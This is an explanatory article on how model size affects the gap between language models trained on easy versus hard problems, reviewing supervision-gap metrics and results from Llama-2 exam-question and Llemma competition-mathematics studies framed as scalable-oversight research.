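# How model size changes the gap between language models trained on easy problems and on hard problems

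## How the gap between easy-trained and hard-trained models is measured

A language model is a neural network that is first trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a wide range of abilities but does not prepare it for any particular task. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of questions with answers. Easy-to-hard generalization is the model's performance on hard test problems when this further training used only easy ones. Researchers measure it because people often most want a model's help with problems whose answers they cannot readily check, and they also struggle to supply correct training answers for those problems. This difficulty is part of a wider problem in AI safety called scalable oversight, which is how to give a model a good training signal when it is hard to tell whether its outputs are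 right.

Correct answers to hard problems, which researchers call labels, take a lot of work to produce, and a fair number turn out wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates of up to 40% among physics PhD holders and PhD students on specialised questions with objective answers. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, that the hardest take days, and that the June 2026 update still had to address errors in 42% of the problems. Nobody has labels for open scientific questions.

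Easy problems are cheap to label, and their labels are mostly correct. If a model trained on them does almost as well on hard problems as one trained on hard problems, the shortage of hard labels matters much less than it seems to. But if the gap between the two grows with model size, the shortage becomes a bigger problem with each generation of models.

### Three scores for one model

Hase and colleagues start from one pretrained model and score it three times on the same hard test. The first score, the floor, is the model's accuracy with no task training, usually from just asking it the questions (zero-shot prompting). The second is its accuracy after training on easy data, and the third, the ceiling, is its accuracy after training on correctly labeled hard data instead. The absolute gap is the third score minus the second, in percentage points, which is the accuracy the model lost by training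 on easy problems rather than hard ones.

An absolute gap of two points can mean very different things, depending on how much training had to offer in the first place. So Hase and colleagues divide. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), is

SGR = (easy-trained − floor) / (hard-trained − floor)

with every score taken on hard test data. An SGR of 1, or 100%, means that easy data worked as well as hard data. At 0, training on easy data did no better than asking the untrained model.

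The comparison is fair only if the two trained models differ in nothing except the difficulty of their training problems, so the scarcity of hard problems limits both training sets. The same small pool must also supply the test problems. One of the exam sets that Hase and colleagues used has 603 college-level questions and 1,143 high school questions. They therefore limited training to 160 examples in every run that fitted new weights, and repeated each run five times with different random draws of training data.

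The floor and the ceiling are both less fixed than their names suggest. The floor depends on how well a plain question draws out what the model can do. Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, an open model from Meta, solved 4.8% of a set of grade-school word problems zero-shot and 56% when the prompt included eight worked examples. Eight examples can't plausibly have taught it arithmetic, so the zero-shot score understated its ability. The ceiling is just the score from training on hard problems, and training on easy problems can beat it. In the paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), reinforcement learning on hard tasks alone did significantly worse than the same training on easy tasks or on all tasks. SGR exceeds 1 when easy training beats the ceiling, and it falls below 0 when easy training leaves the model below the floor.

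Noise can also distort SGR. On a test of 500 problems, each problem counts for 0.2 points of accuracy, and *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that such small variations can matter when the ceiling and floor are close together. If they are ten points apart, an error of two points in the easy-trained score moves SGR by 0.2, which would be enough to create or hide a trend across three or four model sizes.

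### A similar ratio with a different starting point

A neighbouring line of work keeps the hard problems and lowers the quality of the labels instead. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label fresh problems, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The small model is the weak supervisor and the large one the student. The pair stands in for people who have to supervise a system more capable than they are. The measure here is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

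PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student's ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is again the large model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student reached this ceiling, and 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of 0.

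In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), for example, one supervisor had an accuracy of 0.685, its student reached 0.775, and the student's ceiling was 0.898. The student exceeded its supervisor's accuracy by 0.090 out of a possible 0.213, a PGR of about 0.42. But the calculation leaves out the student's accuracy before training, which may already have been well above 0.685.

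Hase and colleagues preferred to use the student's own performance before task training as the baseline because a large model with no task training can greatly outperform a small trained one, as it did in their experiments.

Suppose a small supervisor scores 60 on a hard test. A larger model scores 70 on the same test without any training, 78 after training on easy problems, and 80 after training on hard ones. The SGR for the model trained on easy problems is (78 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 0.8, and its PGR is (78 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.9. The table also shows the larger model before training and a version that training made slightly worse.

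| The larger model | Score on the hard test | SGR formula | PGR formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| After harmful training | 68 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Untrained | 70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Easy-trained | 78 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard-trained | 80 | 1 | 1 |

An untrained student can score 0.5 on the PGR formula, and a student that training has made worse can still score 0.4. Burns and colleagues observed this kind of damage in chess, where some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same models did zero-shot.

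So a PGR of 0.9 and an SGR of 0.8 can describe the same model, and nobody should rank one study above another by comparing the two. With the student's floor in hand, though, the conversion is simple. Call the untrained student's PGR *u*. If all scores come from the same test, then

PGR = u + (1 − u) × SGR

In the example, *u* is 0.5, so 0.5 of the 0.9 was there before training, and training on easy data added the other 0.4.

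Many weak-to-strong papers don't report a floor for the student, which makes the conversion impossible, and their terms can mislead. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), "weak floor" means the supervisor's score, while the large model's zero-shot results are in a separate table. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, does better by running zero-shot prompting as a baseline beside the trained ones, though it still uses PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the supervisor beats the student's ceiling, which sometimes happens when the two models are close in ability. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio to PGR, the error of a large model trained on a limited set of labeled examples divided by the error of the student. A value above 1 means that the weak supervisor's labels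 were worth using.

The two designs also test different flaws in the training data, since easy-to-hard experiments use correct labels on unrepresentative problems, while weak-to-strong experiments use representative problems with some wrong labels. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which is closer to the situation developers of very capable models will face.

### Ways of training, and what counts as size

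"Training on easy data" covers several procedures that change the model by very different amounts. For in-context learning (ICL), the researcher puts a few solved examples, typically eight or ten, into the prompt before the test question, which leaves the model unchanged. For a linear probe, also without changing the model, the researcher records its internal activations for each answer option and fits a weighted sum of them that gives the correct option the highest score.

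Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights using example questions with their answers. QLoRA is a variant that needs less memory because it stores the original weights at reduced precision, keeps them fixed, and trains only a small set of added weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker can be a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to score whole answers or single steps as right or wrong.

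The same model can generalize well or poorly from easy to hard problems depending on how it is trained. A prompt with ten easy examples can hardly teach college physics, so if it raises the score on college physics questions, it has presumably brought out something the model learned in pretraining. Hase and colleagues interpret their own results this way. Reinforcement learning over thousands of problems may do more than that. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares training methods on planning-type tasks. Training on easy instances improved the score on hard ones with every method except plain SFT, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best.

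Model size usually means the number of parameters, the numerical weights a model learns in training. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them, though the labels are rounded (Qwen-7B has 7.7 billion). Burns and colleagues instead measure size by the amount of computation used in pretraining, and their models span seven orders of magnitude on that scale. To compare the two scales, EleutherAI assumes that developers train larger models on proportionally more text, so pretraining compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute means about ten times as many parameters.

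### Who decides what is hard

Measuring the gap first requires sorting problems into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty. They counted school science questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. For mathematical word problems, solutions of two or three steps were easy and solutions of six to eleven steps were hard. They also used expert ratings, the type of thinking a question requires, and the length of questions and answers. Chess has an unusually good human measure because players on the site Lichess attempt the puzzles, and each puzzle gets a rating, on the same Elo scale as the players, based on who solves it.

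Researchers can also use models to sort problems by difficulty. Hase and colleagues added a measure that rates a problem as hard when models of about seven billion parameters assign a low probability to its correct answer. They wanted to imitate a situation in which a weaker party cannot label the problems a stronger one has to solve. Burns and colleagues trained models of several sizes and rated each problem by the size of the smallest model that solved it along with every larger model. If the first, third and fourth of four models succeed and the second fails, the problem's difficulty is the third model's size. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorts problems into ten levels using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from which test-takers answer it correctly.

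Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations among their difficulty measures, although accuracy fell on harder problems under nearly all of them. Burns and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 which of two problems was easier and turned its choices into ratings. The ratings matched human difficulty levels reasonably well in mathematics but poorly on some language tasks. For instance, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, when the extra context may have made them easier for small models. Two studies that both report results on "hard" data may therefore have used quite different problems, which could explain why their trends disagree. Studies can also differ in train-test distance, which is how much harder the test problems are than the training problems. For example, the distance from third-grade science to college physics is larger than the distance from high school to college problems.

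### What could happen as models grow

As models get larger, the recovered share could grow, stay flat, or shrink. It could grow if larger models learn more in pretraining and need only a few easy examples to use it. It could shrink if hard problems increasingly require something that easy ones don't train, in which case supervision with easy data would fall further behind where people need it most. Published results differ. Hase and colleagues found a flat SGR across three sizes of Llama-2, while Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell on chess puzzles.

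Part of the difficulty is that the ratio and the absolute gap need not move together. Rearranging the definition of SGR gives

absolute gap = (1 − SGR) × (ceiling − floor)

so the gap depends on the recovered share and also on how much training could add at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model has a floor of 40, an easy-trained score of 55 and a ceiling of 60. Its SGR is 0.75 and its absolute gap five points. A larger model has a floor of 76, an easy-trained score of 79 and a ceiling of 81. Its SGR is only 0.6, yet its absolute gap has shrunk to two points. Someone deciding whether to pay experts for hard labels would look at the two points and probably not bother. Someone who wants to know whether easy supervision brings out what a larger model can do would worry about the fall from 0.75 to 0.6, at least after checking that it is not noise, since on a range of five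 points a single point of accuracy moves SGR by 0.2.

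## Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on school and college exam questions

Hase and colleagues found a flat SGR across three sizes of Llama-2, but this result comes from one small comparison in the appendix of a much larger study. Almost everything else in the study concerns models of about 70 billion parameters, chiefly Llama-2-70B. Those results are still relevant to the question of size because they show how much SGR varies when size stays fixed and only the task, the training method or the definition of "hard" changes. Any trend with size has to be distinguishable from that variation.

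### Four sets of questions

The questions come from four public sets. ARC contains US grade-school science questions with four answer options each. MMLU-STEM-5 contains only high school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, taken from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts. GSM8k contains grade-school mathematics word problems without answer options. Random guessing scores 25% on ARC and MMLU and 0% on GSM8k, and always giving the more common answer on StrategyQA would score about 54%.

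Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty, though no question set has annotations for all seven. They set the cutoffs for easy and hard questions as follows and left out the questions in between.

| Questions | Sorted by | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 |
| ARC | Type of thinking (Bloom's scale, from remembering to evaluating) | 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 |
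| MMLU-STEM-5 | School level | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Facts to combine | 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 |
| GSM8k | Steps in the solution | 2 to 3 | 6 to 11 |
| Several sets | Question length, answer length, or difficulty for small models | Up to the 30th percentile | From the 70th percentile |

For the last of these measures, Hase and colleagues trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters (Falcon, Mistral, Persimmon and the first Llama) on between 5 and 900 examples each, then averaged the probability the models gave to the correct answer. A zero-shot variant skipped the training. On ARC, the correlation between this measure and the human ones never exceeded 0.14, so the questions that are hard for small models are largely different from the ones that people call hard.

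### Easy and hard training data at 70 billion parameters

The main results use in-context learning, with ten solved examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k. Adding more examples helped little. The examples for StrategyQA and GSM8k also included written-out reasoning, which helps a lot on both.

In two cases, Llama-2-70B answered a hard question correctly after a prompt with easier examples. One is a GSM8k problem that asks what a man pays in a year for a driver who charges by the mile and also gets a monthly bonus. The model worked through its eight steps correctly after seeing four examples of two or three steps each. The other is a college computer science question about the minimum time needed to run six instructions in parallel, where the right answer is 3. With no examples, the model favoured the answer 1, with a probability of 32.3%. After four high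 school examples it chose 3, but only narrowly, with 27.1% against 26.7% for the runner-up.

The table gives accuracy on hard test questions for Llama-2-70B with in-context learning, and SGR with its 95% confidence interval.

| Hard test questions | Easy examples | Hard examples | Absolute gap | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | 89.7 | 89.9 | 0.2 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC, by expert rating | 88.2 | 88.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
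| ARC, by type of thinking | 85.9 | 85.9 | 0.0 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU-STEM-5, college | 53.5 | 53.6 | 0.1 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA, 4 to 5 facts | 66.2 | 68.3 | 2.1 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8k, 6 to 11 steps | 23.7 | 28.2 | 4.5 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Hase and colleagues summarize the recovered share as 70% to 100%. The point estimates fall in that range, but most of the intervals are too wide to confirm it. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling both the test questions and the five training runs 100,000 times, so they reflect chance variation in both. Only ARC, with 1,588 hard test questions, has an interval as narrow as ±0.10. The interval for MMLU, with 603, runs from 0.38 to 1.56, so easy examples may have recovered well under half of what hard examples add, or done considerably better than hard examples. The interval for StrategyQA, with 427 questions, runs from below 0 to 1.65.

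The paper's p-values come from a test of whether SGR differs from 0, that is, whether easy examples helped at all. They are 0.016 for MMLU and 0.013 for GSM8k, both below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.079 for StrategyQA, which is above it. The low p-values are not evidence that SGR is close to 1.

The SGR column partly obscures how the absolute gaps differ between tasks. On the multiple-choice science questions, training on easy examples gave practically the same accuracy as training on hard ones. With easy examples, accuracy was two points lower on trivia questions that need several facts, and four and a half points lower on long GSM8k word problems. Hase and colleagues point out that the GSM8k loss disappears when the test covers problems of all lengths, where the two kinds of examples gave 45.4% and 45.8%. Training on easy examples gave better accuracy on the easy problems, 68.3%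 against 62.3%, which made up for the loss on the hard ones. This is relevant to someone who needs a model for ordinary word problems, but it doesn't help someone who needs the long ones solved.

SGR also depended on the training method. On college MMLU questions it was 0.97 with in-context learning, 0.74 with QLoRA and 0.69 with a linear probe. On GSM8k it was about 0.8 with in-context learning and 0.5 with QLoRA. On ARC, by contrast, QLoRA training on easy data worked slightly better than training on hard data under all three human measures.

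The result also depended on how the same questions were sorted. When Hase and colleagues sorted StrategyQA by question length, they reported accuracies of 60.7% untrained, 64.2% with easy examples and 68.8% with hard ones, which give an SGR of only 0.43. When they sorted it by difficulty for small models, the accuracies were 26.9%, 66.6% and 83.6%. That gives an SGR of 0.70, at the edge of the range they quote, but the absolute gap between easy and hard examples is 17 points, by far the largest in the study. They designed this second measure to imitate people who cannot label the problems they want solved. I would not rely on the 17-point gap alone, though, because an untrained score far below 50% means that the obvious answers to these questions are wrong, and a few hard examples may simply have taught the model to avoid them.

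Where the gap is small, the price and quality of labels can matter more than difficulty. Hase and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on 10 to 320 examples, assuming that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one. At equal cost, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. The exceptions were StrategyQA and ARC sorted by type of thinking, where hard data eventually matched or beat easy data. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy data became the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. This ratio is plausible, since experts are estimated to score 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

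### The comparison across three sizes

Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters ten high school questions or ten college questions from MMLU-STEM-5, then tested each model on the remaining college questions. In the published version of their paper (August 2024), they describe SGR as near 100% at every size. They reported the value for each size in the first version (January 2024).

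| Llama-2 size | Untrained | High school examples | College examples | Absolute gap | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.2 | 35.8 | 35.4 | −0.4 | 1.09 |
| 13B | 38.0 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 70B | 48.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

The absolute gap never exceeds 0.4 points, or two to three of the 603 questions. SGR falls to 0.75 at 13 billion parameters only because examples of either kind added at most 1.6 points there, so a difference of two or three questions is a quarter of the gain. Neither this dip nor the value above 1 at 7 billion parameters indicates a trend.

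But the same noise weakens the evidence for a flat trend. The interval of ±0.59 around the 70B value allows a true gap of roughly three points. Hase and colleagues published no intervals for the two smaller models, and the 13B interval is probably wider still. The recovered share could easily have risen or fallen by a third between 7B and 70B and still produced these nine accuracies.

The comparison also covers only one question set, one training method and one step in difficulty, from high school to college. That step is small for Llama-2-70B, which scored 58.0% on high school questions and 53.5% on college questions with high school examples in the prompt. But on GSM8k, it scored 68.3% on short problems and 23.7% on long ones after easy examples. Among the six main comparisons at 70B, easy training fell furthest behind hard training on GSM8k, and the published results don't show whether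 a 7B model would fall behind by more or less.

In-context learning also recovered the most on MMLU at 70B. If the size comparison had used the probe or QLoRA, the 70B value would have been about 0.7, leaving room for higher or lower values at other sizes. Computing requirements don't explain why the probe and QLoRA runs on the smaller models are missing, since smaller models need less computation. A typical experiment with the 70B model took about ten hours on four graphics processors, and the probes took almost no time once the researchers had stored the model's activations.

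Ten college questions in a prompt are also a small amount of hard training data. A model fine-tuned on thousands of college problems might score well above 53.6%, and training on easy problems might then recover a smaller share of the larger gain. There were too few college questions to test this. With 160 training examples from both high school and college questions, the probe and QLoRA scored about 53% on the whole MMLU selection, below the 56.8% reached with ten examples in a prompt.

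The researchers' conclusion from the size comparison became more cautious between versions. In January 2024 they wrote that scalable oversight "does not become harder as models scale up". By August they claimed that easy supervision remains effective as models get larger. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a post for the Allen Institute for AI, where he did the work as an intern, took the result to suggest that easy training will stay about as good as hard training as models become more capable, "in settings like these". The qualifier is important because those settings are ten-example prompts on exam questions one school level apart.

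### Third-grade questions for a college exam

To study a larger difference in difficulty between training and test questions, Hase and colleagues still tested on college MMLU questions but replaced the high school examples with eighth-grade or third-grade science questions from ARC. They did this for Llama-2-70B, Meta's chat-tuned version of it, and two other open models, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B and Alibaba's Qwen-72B. The table gives the accuracies and resulting SGR for two of the four models, with ten examples in the prompt.

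| Examples in the prompt | Llama-2-70B | SGR | Mixtral-8x7B | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 |
| Third grade | 51.3 | 0.57 | 52.8 | 0.64 |
| Eighth grade | 52.2 | 0.74 | 53.9 | 0.80 |
| High school | 53.5 | 0.97 | 55.3 | 1.02 |
| College | 53.6 | 1 | 55.2 | 1 |

In both Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, the recovered share falls as the examples get easier. Accuracy is only 2.3 points lower with third-grade examples than with college examples for Llama-2-70B, and 2.4 points lower for Mixtral. But the kinds of examples rank in the same order in both models, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for one model alone. The chat model and Qwen show almost no decline, and each model's scores with the four kinds of examples were within a point of one another.

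Going from third- or eighth-grade examples to the college test also changes the question set. The third- and eighth-grade examples come from ARC and are all science questions, while the college test includes mathematics and computer science, so some of the decline could come from the change of subject. When Hase and colleagues varied difficulty within a single set, the pattern was less regular. On GSM8k, training examples with four or five steps gave 24.7% on the hard problems, only a point better than examples with two or three steps. Only hard examples gave a larger improvement, to 28.2%. On ARC, the level of the examples made no visible difference.

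All three sizes of Llama-2 were tested on the short step from high school to college, but only models in the 70B class were tested on the long step from third grade, so the results don't show whether the effect of size depends on distance. If a 7B model loses most of its gain when trained on third-grade examples, the recovered share would rise with size at the long distance while staying flat at the short one. The opposite is also possible. Testing all three sizes with all four kinds of training examples would have settled the question for this test. A finer scale of difficulty, such as the ten levels in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, makes such a comparison more informative.

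The widest difficulty gap in the study is between third-grade and college questions. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to questions that people can't label reliably with any amount of effort, such as open scientific problems, because measuring accuracy requires known correct answers.

### What the examples add

Hase and colleagues believe that easy examples mainly draw out what a model learned in pretraining. If so, the difficulty of the examples should matter little. They suggest that the examples may push the model to answer from an internal representation of which statements are true, which should work the same way for third-grade and college material.

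To check whether the examples only teach the answer format, Hase and colleagues used ChatGPT to write trivial questions in the same format, such as which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow. In this experiment, Llama-2-70B scored 48.8% on college MMLU questions without examples, 52.7% with trivial ones, 54.0% with high school ones and 53.6% with college ones. On StrategyQA, without written-out reasoning, the scores were 60.9%, 65.3%, 67.5% and 61.0% in the same order. They conclude that format alone can't explain their results, since every prompt had the same format and accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples. The best prompt beat the others at the 0.05 level in three of four comparisons.

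Format doesn't explain all of the gain, but it seems to explain much of it. Trivial questions, such as ones about cheese, recovered about 80% of the gain from college examples on MMLU with Llama-2-70B, and about 60% with Mixtral. They added 3.9 points for Llama-2-70B, against 3.0 points for third-grade science questions in the distance test. An SGR near 1 from high school questions is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and SGR may stay flat across sizes partly because models of every size pick up a format equally well from any examples.

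Hase and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work on BERT, a much smaller language model that Google released in 2018, which did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy data than after training on hard data. They attribute the difference to how much more a model like Llama-2-70B learns in pretraining, which gives it more knowledge to draw on. If they are right, the recovered share should rise with size at some point. No such rise appears between 7B and 70B, so either the rise is over by 7B, at least for exam questions, or the comparison is too noisy to detect it. Earlier work with OpenAI's GPT-3 models fits neither explanation well, since prompts with more complex examples beat simpler ones on StrategyQA and GSM8k, the two sets where Llama-2-70B also lost the most.

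### Test questions in the pretraining data

The researchers acknowledge another weakness in all of these results. They could not verify that the open models' pretraining data excluded the test questions. A model that has seen a hard question with its answer may be recalling the answer rather than generalizing from easy problems.

Qwen-72B looks like an example of this. The three models scored as follows on the hard StrategyQA questions, with four worked examples in the prompt.

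| Model | Untrained | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 60.9 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.8 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-72B | 55.7 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 1.01 |

Qwen started below the other two models and gained 29 points from four examples, while the others gained four to six. Hase and colleagues infer that Qwen's developers had trained it on StrategyQA data with written-out reasoning. If so, the prompt probably served as a cue for material the model had already been trained on, and an easy example works as well as a hard one for that. Qwen's perfect SGR is therefore not evidence of easy-to-hard generalization.

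Leaked questions could distort a trend with size in the same way. Larger models tend to memorize more of their pretraining text, so if that text includes test questions, the recovered share could appear to hold steady or rise with size. Llama-2's MMLU accuracies show no jump like Qwen's on StrategyQA, though a milder effect would be hard to spot. Hase and colleagues recommend that future studies use test questions that are private or written after the model's pretraining cutoff.

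## Llemma at 7 and 34 billion parameters on competition mathematics and code

The Llama-2 comparison used multiple-choice exam questions and prompts with ten examples. Competition mathematics is more demanding because a model has to write out a solution and reach the answer itself, and there are enough problems to fine-tune on thousands of them. Zhiqing Sun, Longhui Yu and colleagues did this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (NeurIPS 2024), mainly to test whether a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems can also judge solutions to hard ones. The models that write the solutions, which they call generators, have 7 or 34 billion parameters. At each size, they trained generators on easy problems and on problems of every level, which gives a second comparison across sizes.

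The generators started from Llemma, an open model for mathematics. Its developers took Code Llama, Meta's programming version of Llama-2, and continued its pretraining on mathematical material.

### The problems and the training solutions

The problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 questions from contests such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, which are US competitions for school students. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* quotes its creators as saying that most of the problems don't yield to a straightforward use of school mathematics. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. A typical level 5 problem asks for the sum of all two-digit numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when they divide 109. (They are 15, 21 and 35, so the answer is 71.)

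Sun and colleagues counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They tested on MATH500, a subset of 500 problems that other researchers had already used, kept another 500 for validation, and left 11,500 for training. According to *MATH-500*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, the test set has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones.

The solutions in MATH skip many steps, which makes them hard for a model to imitate, so the researchers trained on solutions written by other models. One set, PRM800K, has solutions from an early GPT-4 without instruction training, filtered for correct final answers. The other, MetaMath, has ChatGPT solutions, which the researchers consider better.

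A solution can reach the correct final answer through incorrect reasoning. One easy problem in the researchers' prompts asks for an integer *k* that satisfies an equation in logarithms of factorials. The correct answer is 5. The PRM800K solution reduces the equation to *k*! = 100, which no integer satisfies, and then gives 5 because 5! is the first factorial above 100. The MetaMath solution reaches *k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2) = 100, which is false for 5, but still gives 5 as the answer.

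### Easy and full training at both sizes

Three choices in the study complicate any calculation of SGR. The ceiling comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all five levels rather than on hard problems alone, the main results cover the whole test set, including the easy levels, and Sun and colleagues published no zero-shot score to use as a true floor. They chose not to report SGR or PGR because some of their models trained only on easy problems beat models trained on every level.

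The nearest substitute for the floor is the untrained Llemma's score with four solved examples of mixed difficulty in its prompt. The last column of the table below uses that score in the SGR formula, so its values are rough calculations from the published accuracies, not results that the researchers reported. The trained models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text and so gives one fixed solution per problem.

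| Training solutions | Size | Prompted, untrained | Easy-trained | Trained on all levels | Absolute gap | Approximate share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 7B | 16.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| MetaMath | 34B | about 21 | 32.2 | 35.4 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| PRM800K | 7B | about 13 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| PRM800K | 34B | about 18 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

With MetaMath, the recovered share falls from 0.91 to 0.78 as the model grows from 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the absolute gap more than doubles. With PRM800K, neither the share nor the gap changes.

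The decline with MetaMath, which suggests that easy supervision works less well for larger models, is within the noise. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about two points, or ten problems. The gap is 3.2 points (16 problems) at 34B and 1.4 points (seven problems) at 7B. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels some of the error, but not enough to make the nine-problem difference between the gaps convincing. A two-point error in the easy-trained score at 34B would move the recovered share by 0.14, as much as the whole decline. With PRM800K the same error would move it by about 0.27, so the flat trend there is no more reliable than the falling one.

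The stand-in floor may be too low or too high. The researchers ran the prompting experiments with some randomness in word choice (a temperature of 0.9), which usually lowers accuracy in mathematics. But a prompt with four solved examples, some of them hard, should do better than a bare question. Raising both MetaMath floors by five points would make the shares 0.86 and 0.66, and lowering them by five would make them 0.93 and 0.84. The share falls with size in each case, but the size of the drop depends on the true floor, which nobody measured.

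The training runs also differed in more than model size. For MetaMath, the researchers trained the 34B model with a lower learning rate than the 7B model and cut off its training texts at 768 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 1,024. Solutions to hard problems tend to be longer, so the shorter cutoff may have affected them more. That would probably have lowered the 34B ceiling and made the gap smaller.

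If the contrast between the two sets of solutions is real, the researchers suggest it may arise because low-quality solutions teach a model only the format of the task, while high-quality ones can teach it how to solve the problems. The gap would then stay small with PRM800K at any model size, for the same reason that trivial questions gave Llama-2 most of its gain. It would also mean that a small gap sometimes reflects training data from which a model can learn little, and that a model loses more by not training on hard solutions when those solutions are better.

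### Two scores for one model

The 7B model trained on easy MetaMath solutions has an accuracy of 30.0% in the main comparison and 28.8% in the paper's table of reinforcement-learning results, although both were measured with greedy decoding on the same 500 problems.

The lower score of 28.8% is not a misprint, because it matches the second table's scores by difficulty, which are 44.1% on the easy levels and 14.9% on the hard ones. Using EvalScope's problem counts, those correspond to 105 and 39 correct answers, or 144 out of 500. A score of 30.0% would need 150. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which most likely comes from a second training run or a different saved version of the model. The 7B model trained on all levels has a smaller mismatch. Its level scores add up to 159 correct answers (31.8%), but its overall score of 31.4% corresponds to 157.

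A difference of six problems is almost as large as the whole 7B gap in the main comparison. Using 28.8 instead of 30.0 widens the absolute gap at 7B from 1.4 to 2.6 points and lowers the recovered share from 0.91 to 0.82. The recovered share for MetaMath then falls only from 0.82 to 0.78, which is too small a change to call a trend.

### Accuracy on the hard levels

The split by difficulty also changes what the gap measures. An appendix gives the 7B scores on levels 4 and 5 alone and includes a model trained only on those levels, whose score is the proper ceiling for SGR.

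| Levels that Llemma-7B trained on | MetaMath, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 | PRM800K, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 13.7 | 9.9 |

For Llemma-7B, training on hard problems beat training on easy ones by one problem out of 262 with MetaMath and by two with PRM800K. There is no floor for these levels, but with MetaMath, easy training recovers more than 90% of the gap between floor and ceiling for any floor up to 10%. Easy solutions were therefore about as useful as hard ones on this test. But Llemma-7B solved very few hard problems after any kind of training, and with a ceiling of 15%, easy training could not fall far behind.

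Training on all levels came last in both columns, although the main comparison treats it as the ceiling. Its lead over easy training on the full test came entirely from the easy levels. With MetaMath, the model trained on all levels scored 51.7% on the easy levels, against 44.1% for the easy-trained model, but did slightly worse on the hard levels. A simple explanation is the amount of data, since levels 1 to 3 contain less than half of the problems in MATH. At 7B, then, the gap in the main comparison doesn't measure a failure to generalize from easy problems to hard ones.

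It is unknown whether that is also true at 34B, because the paper doesn't compare easy and full training on the hard levels at that size. Its figures give the 34B model's accuracy on levels 4 and 5 only after easy training. The gap on the hard levels would be about six points if all 16 problems behind the 3.2-point gap were hard, and zero or slightly negative if the 34B model behaved like the 7B model. Outsiders would have to train the 34B generators again to measure the gap, because the six models in the researchers' Hugging Face account, ScalableMath, are all 7B and trained on levels 1 to 3.

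### Reward models as judges of hard solutions

The researchers base their case for easy supervision on reward models, which they also call evaluators. They reason that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to check may carry over to hard problems even where the ability to solve doesn't. Unlike an answer key, a reward model trained on easy problems can also score a solution to a hard problem whose answer nobody knows.

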